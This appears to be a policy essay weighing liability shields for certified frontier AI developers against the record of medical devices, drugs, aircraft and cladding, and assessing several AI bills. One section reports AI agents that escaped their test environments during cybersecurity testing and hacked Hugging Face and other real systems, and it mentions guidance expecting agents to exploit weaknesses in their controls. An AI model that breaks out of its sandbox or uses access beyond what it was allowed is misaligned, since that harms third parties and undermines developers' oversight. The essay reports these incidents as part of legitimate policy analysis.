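Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protected suppliers as long as they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though other changes may have contributed. Companies that designed and made implants could still be sued under state law, except where *Riegel* later protected a fully approved device. The episode is therefore strong evidence for protecting a supplier that earns almost nothing from a dangerous product and has no control over its design, but weak evidence for protecting the designer.

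Galasso and Luo's 2024 study looked at lawsuits against manufacturers themselves. It covered 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and more than 215,000 federal claims that courts had grouped into large proceedings. While a company was fighting such claims, its chance of applying to the FDA in a typical year to sell a new device of the same type fell by about 40%, from about 37% to about 22%. Competitors selling the same type of device also applied less often, but the drop was only about half as large.

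The slowdown continued through the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, and ended around the second year after it finished. It did not spread to a company's other products, and patenting did not fall. One likely cause is that companies feared claimants would use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. If so, lawsuits can delay the safer replacement that patients need. Keeping redesigns out of evidence, as federal courts already do in many circumstances, would address that problem and harm victims much less than immunity would.

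Companies also respond to the risk of future lawsuits, and the evidence there suggests that liability can encourage innovation instead. Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. Their data covered a single period, so they could not prove that liability caused the spending. Galasso and Luo later found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that prevented injuries.

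### Did devices become less safe after *Riegel*?

Since February 2008, *Riegel* has barred most injury claims over fully approved devices but not over devices that went through the FDA's quicker clearance. This should allow a good test of whether the protected devices became more dangerous, because a researcher could compare injury rates for the two groups before and after the ruling.

The available studies do not make that comparison. Galasso and Luo confirm that lawsuits over fully approved devices fell after the ruling, relative to high-risk devices that the FDA had only cleared. They use this change to estimate how lawsuits affect the number of new products, not how the loss of liability affected injuries.

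They do examine how product safety changed around lawsuits in general. Devices that companies introduced during litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and those introduced after it had fewer still. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies filed more safety-related patents during litigation, though the increase faded when it ended. These results fit the view that lawsuits push companies towards safer products. But the researchers had no figures for how many patients used each device, so a device with fewer reports may have had fewer users. Doctors may also have stopped giving those types of device to their sickest patients.

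Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after *Riegel* approvals rose in high-risk device categories relative to low-risk ones. Supporters of shields could say that more treatments for serious conditions were reaching patients, while opponents could say that companies were taking risks that the threat of lawsuits had previously deterred. Both may be right, and the number of approvals does not measure how many patients benefited or were harmed. Gentry and McMichael also found changes in how doctors treated patients, which suggests that some of the legal risk had moved from manufacturers to doctors.

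Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the opposite case, in which the FDA relaxed its review of some types of device but companies could still be sued. More new products appeared, especially from smaller companies, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe injuries and other serious events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced greater liability. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits can partly substitute for advance review. The finding favours lighter approval, but only while people can still sue. If a liability shield required only an undemanding certificate, neither a strict regulator nor a court would check the product.

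### A shield in exchange for oversight

In a 2025 paper, Dean Ball proposed much the same exchange as the first version of SB 813, in which developers who accept private certification are protected from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. He argues that developers will not submit to certifiers without something in return, but would do so to escape uncertain lawsuits. On this view, the public gives up a doubtful claim after a disaster in exchange for checks that may prevent it. The argument does not require certifiers to be right about everything.

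The earlier example shows when that is a good bargain. Assume strict liability and a voluntary certificate that requires the $30 million safeguard. Without the certificate, the developer with $4 billion of assets would not buy the safeguard. Certification would cost it $30 million plus fees but spare it $40 million of expected damages, so it would probably accept. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Victims would lose $40 million of expected compensation but still be slightly better off, because their expected uncompensated harm would fall from $60 million to $50 million.

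Offering a shield to a developer that can pay damages in full is a bad bargain. That developer would have bought the safeguard anyway, so expected harm stays at $50 million, while victims who would have received full compensation now receive none. A shield therefore improves safety most among developers that liability barely affects and least among those with the most to lose. A voluntary scheme with one rule for everyone would attract both groups.

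A legislature can also simply require the checks, as the FRONTIER Act would. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill after criticism of their Great American AI Act draft, and it keeps the draft's twice-yearly assessments by a licensed IVO. According to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, the assessments would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need an auditor to confirm that they follow their own published plans. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

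King mentions no liability protection for developers among the bill's terms. Fathom, which sponsored the original SB 813, welcomed the bill as a way to build "a competitive market of independent verifiers" and didn't ask for a shield in its statement either. If Congress passes the bill, the largest developers will have to accept outside checks, so there will be no need to offer them immunity in return. But the bill is still before two House committees. If it fails, Ball's argument regains some force, since California's voluntary scheme gives developers little reason to join.

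Supporters of immunity can point to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Many people credit it with making the modern internet possible. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, accept this but urge lawmakers not to repeat the policy for AI, because the same protection let platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. Thirty years after the law passed, American courts have begun to allow claims over the design of social media products as a way around the immunity.

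## How far do these cases carry over to frontier AI, and what would they require of a shield?

Families' ability to sue Boeing and Arconic did not prevent the two 737 MAX crashes or the Grenfell Tower fire. The histories of certified products are therefore strong evidence about who pays when a certified product turns out to be unsafe, but weak evidence about whether the threat of lawsuits makes products safer.

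Frontier AI differs from aircraft, cladding and medicines in ways that mostly strengthen the objection to a shield. Developers hold most of the safety information, the tests are new, and models keep changing after release. The size of the possible losses weakens the objection, because no developer could pay for the worst of them. A shield drafted to avoid the failures in these cases would protect a certified developer from punitive damages and little else, and few developers would seek a certificate for that protection.

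### What each case can prove

The MAX and Grenfell cases show that certification can fail badly under different arrangements. A government agency certified the aircraft, relying on Boeing's staff, and a private body that Arconic paid certified the panels. The cases also show that victims can recover money when the maker has no liability shield, but they can't show what a shield would do, because neither maker had one.

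Only the drug and device cases show the effects of a liability shield. The best comparisons involve patients who differed in little except their legal rights. Diana Levine, injured by a brand-name drug, won compensation, while Karen Bartlett, injured by a generic, won a verdict but received nothing from it. Michigan patients who never sued over Vioxx because they thought a lawsuit was hopeless got no share of Merck's settlement. The comparison between Medtronic's wire and DePuy's hip is rougher because the injuries differed.

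All of these products became well known because they failed, so the cases cannot show how often certified products fail. Fatal airliner crashes are very rare, and a shield for a product with that record would seldom deprive a victim of compensation. Nobody can yet give a failure rate for frontier models.

### Did the threat of lawsuits make anyone more careful?

Liability did not guarantee safety in the product cases, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make AI developers liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Boeing let MCAS move the tail based on a single sensor, although American juries could punish the company for a crash. Arconic kept selling its panels in Britain for years after a consultant asked who would be responsible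 for a deadly fire. Stricter fire rules, not the fear of lawsuits, ended its sales of polyethylene cassettes in Spain.

But disasters are by definition cases in which deterrence failed, and the record leaves out crashes that were prevented because a company's lawyers insisted on a second sensor.

The shielded products do not settle the question either. Medtronic sold and recalled the Sprint Fidelis before *Riegel*, so it could not be sure of protection. DePuy had no protection, and its hip failed anyway. Michigan's immunity covered about 3% of Americans, too few to change how Merck tested Vioxx.

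The better evidence for deterrence is Galasso and Luo's finding that devices introduced during or after litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries, but it is only moderately strong. The claim that liability compensates people is better supported, so a legislator who doubts that lawsuits deter anyone still has to explain who will pay the injured.

### The AI agents that got out of their tests

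In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environment during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that an unreleased research model was the main cause of the breach. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

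The intrusions happened even though all three companies had published safety frameworks and none had a liability shield. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*.

An internal OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. After the alarm, the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The FAA made a similar judgement when it let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash.

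These incidents were far smaller than the disasters the bills are meant to address. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI labs had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The incidents are evidence of how developers handle warnings, but only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

They also expose a gap in schemes that certify models for release. Boeing's test flights mainly endangered the crews on board, but an AI model can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, would cover internal use of models as well as their release.

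### Would victims be paid if there were no shield?

The Boeing families relied on claims that American courts had heard many times, but victims of an AI agent may have less precedent to rely on. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

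The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being liable under current law. Negligence claims do not require intent, so the gap in liability is probably widest where the developer took reasonable care. Claims for purely financial loss are also difficult in many American courts, and an intrusion into a company's computers may cause only financial loss.

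This weakens the objection to shields a little, because a shield takes less from people whose claims were already doubtful. But a shield would stop courts from settling those doubts. Congress could settle them instead. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

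### How frontier AI differs from the other products

In every product case the maker held the decisive evidence, and AI developers hold at least as much. Outsiders can test a released model, which they could not easily do with a cladding system, but they cannot examine an unreleased one without the developer's consent. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

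OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings of May and June fell outside those dates, so the public account of them comes from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing it, whereas Arconic did not publish its failed fire tests. But a court can order a company to hand over documents and does not have to rely on what the company chooses to disclose, which strengthens the objection to a shield that ends cases early.

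Tests for frontier AI are also much less mature. Aviation regulators had decades of crash investigations behind their standards and still missed the fault in MCAS. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies issued the first government guidance on incidents in the training and testing of AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices and advises developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The FDA uses clinical trials to make a comparable judgement about a drug, but nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe.

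A certificate based on such tests should carry less weight than an aircraft's. Supporters of shields can fairly answer that juries would be guessing too, since no settled practice shows them what a careful AI developer does. Strict liability would also avoid that problem, because the jury would not have to decide whether the developer had been careful.

AI models change after approval more than most certified products do, because developers retrain them and connect them to new tools. Medtronic needed the FDA's permission to alter a lead, whereas Kingspan changed its foam and kept using the old test result. The FRONTIER Act lists examples of changes that may call for reassessing catastrophic risk: enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and adding a feature. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, when someone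 discovers a new way to use it.

AI is easier to fix than a medical implant in one respect, because a developer can within hours restrict a model that runs on its own computers, while surgeons had implanted Medtronic's leads in more than 250,000 patients. This is another reason not to grant a complete shield, which would remove the financial reason to make a cheap and quick repair. However, a developer cannot recall the copies of a model once it has published the weights.

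The possible losses from frontier AI have no obvious upper limit. A single model may serve millions of people, so one flaw can cause harm in many places on the same day. The objection to shields is weaker for losses this large, because liability cannot fully deter a company whose assets are smaller than the harm (the judgment-proof problem) or fully compensate its victims. Insurers also have no record of such losses to use in setting premiums.

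Whether a developer could pay a large judgment depends on its finances. The FRONTIER Act would treat a company as a "large" frontier developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with many billions in revenue might survive a $1 billion judgment, but one near that threshold might not. A shield would deprive the first company's victims of money they could have collected, while the second company's victims would lose little because they could have collected little anyway. Those victims would need insurance or a compensation fund with or without the shield.

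### Five conditions for a shield

A shield should first guard against concealment like Arconic's, which hid its cassette test. A developer should lose its protection if it withheld information that would have mattered to a careful certifier, and a court should decide whether it did. In Michigan's federal courts, the exception for deceiving the FDA was nearly useless because it depended on the agency's own finding of fraud. Michigan's law also required patients to show what the FDA would have decided if it had known the withheld information. The developer should have to prove what it disclosed, because it has the records.

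Claimants also need the certification file before a judge considers dismissing the case. The Sprint Fidelis patients had only a redacted copy. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests but require developers to publish redacted versions.

Heavy penalties for failing to report incidents may not be enough to make companies report them. In November 2026, officials of the White House task force on AI urged federal agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. A narrower statute could bar claimants from using a promptly filed report as an admission of fault but still let them prove the underlying facts.

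A certificate should also stop protecting a developer that learns of a new danger and does nothing. Medtronic allegedly kept selling the old lead after the FDA had approved a better one, and the courts held that it was entitled to do so. Suppose a developer obtains a certificate in January. In May its testers find that the model, once connected to a new tool, can get around a limit that the certifier relied on. The developer leaves the tool in place, and in August the model causes a disaster. A shield that depends only on the certificate's dates would cover the developer. If the statute instead ended protection for a developer that failed to restrict the tool or make it safe within 14 days, the shield would lapse by mid-June.

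The FRONTIER Act contains some of what such a shield would need. A verifier that decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must tell the government and the developer within seven days, and the developer then has seven days to respond. That is much faster than the British Board of Agrément's three-year reviews, but the first seven days begin only once the verifier has noticed the problem. The law should therefore count what the developer's safety staff knew as the developer's knowledge. At OpenAI, on-call staff judged the June alarm harmless, and a rule based only on what directors knew would have excluded what those staff knew.

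Bartlett and the Michigan patients show why a shield should leave compensation alone and limit only punitive damages. The Ethiopian crash families accepted a similar deal with Boeing in 2021. Several states, including New Jersey and Ohio, already bar punitive damages over FDA-approved drugs unless the company deceived the agency. The drawback is that courts could no longer use Weil's remedy against certified developers after a near miss. The duty to act on new dangers would restore some of the lost deterrence, since a developer that ignored the near miss would again face punitive damages.

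The right to compensation is worth little if the company has no money, as the women with PIP breast implants found. A developer that wants a shield should therefore carry insurance or pay into a fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States, each plant has its own insurance, and the nuclear companies contribute to a shared pool once that runs out. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million, according to PPC Land (2026). A similar rule for AI might require each developer to buy $1 billion of cover. If one of five developers in the pool caused a disaster with $4 billion of losses, its insurer would pay the first billion and each of the five would pay $600 million of the rest, so they would all have a reason to care about each other's safety.

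Weil doubts that the nuclear model would carry over to AI. Scientists broadly agree on how to prevent nuclear accidents, and he argues that if a government covered AI's worst losses without comparable regulation, it would be giving up on reducing them. His objection is strongest against a taxpayer-financed fund, because an industry pool leaves the cost with the companies that create the risk.

Finally, the maker and the certifier should not be immune at the same time. The Sprint Fidelis patients could not sue Medtronic on most of their claims, and they could not sue the FDA over its discretionary decisions either. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers almost completely. In cases of death or serious injury, plaintiffs could sue only for wilful misconduct and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, with no access to documents until the judge had ruled on a motion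 to dismiss. A business that lost $1 billion of property could not sue the verifier at all.

The bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. That may deter careless verification, but it would not compensate victims. The developer must therefore remain liable, as Trahan's separate draft would ensure.

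### California's and Illinois's bills against the conditions

| Condition | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, as enacted | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ends protection if information was withheld | Only for intentional misconduct | No protection to lose; a jury may weigh the concealment | Only if the harm was intentional or reckless |
| Duty to act on new dangers | None | None | Protocol must describe monitoring and response |
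| Victims keep the right to compensation | No | Yes | Not for the largest harms |
| Insurance or fund | None | None | None |
| Maker and certifier not both immune | Doubtful; committee staff named only the Attorney General as another defendant | Met; neither is immune | Requires no certifier |

California's enacted law does well mainly because it offers no shield, but it does little to expose a bad audit. According to the text in GovBuddy, each designated IVO must report yearly to the state agency and the legislature on its standards, funding and governance, but not on what it found at any developer. The clause on lawsuits covers any audit that follows an identified standard, and it does not require the auditor to be a designated IVO. So a victim's lawyer would have to ask who did the audit as well as what it covered.

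SB 3444 handles the most serious harms badly. Its shield covered harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harm that a model caused without meaningful human intervention through conduct that would be a crime for a human. An agent that broke into outside systems on its own and did $1 billion of damage would qualify. The shield depended on documents that the developer had to publish before releasing the model, and it is unclear how that condition would apply to a model still in testing. A developer could also skip a new protocol if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Kingspan relied on the test of an earlier foam, which shows the danger of leaving that judgement to the maker.

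The shield in the Illinois bill was to lapse if federal law imposed overlapping requirements, so passage of the FRONTIER Act would probably have ended it before a victim faced both an immune developer and an immune verifier.

### Would anyone want so limited a shield?

A shield that met all five conditions might attract no developers. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a one-in-ten chance of owing $2 billion in punitive damages if it does. Its expected cost is $10 million a year in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. If certification costs $5 million a year, a complete shield is worth buying because it saves $12 million. A shield against punitive damages alone saves only $2 million, so the developer would decline it.

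The figures are invented, but the point is sound. The developers most likely to meet the shield's conditions would gain the least from it, because a careful company that hid nothing and acted on every warning would rarely face punitive damages anyway. The limited shield has some extra value in states such as California and New York, which do not let companies insure against punitive damages. It would also let a certified company end the most unpredictable part of a lawsuit early. These benefits would probably not attract enough developers to a voluntary scheme.

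Legislators can require the checks without granting immunity in exchange. Illinois has done so, according to Tam, by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028. The proposals in Congress had not become law by late November 2026, and until they do, much of the country has to rely on developers to allow outside checks voluntarily.

Insurance could also supply the missing incentive to get certified. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Politico that compulsory cover would push insurers to assess the risks realistically. Suppose the developer in the example has to buy $1 billion of cover for $15 million a year, and the insurer takes a third off the premium for certified companies. The $5 million discount and the $2 million saving on punitive damages together exceed the cost of the certificate, so the developer applies, and its victims keep their claims.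 An insurer would offer that discount only if it believed that certified developers caused about a third less harm.
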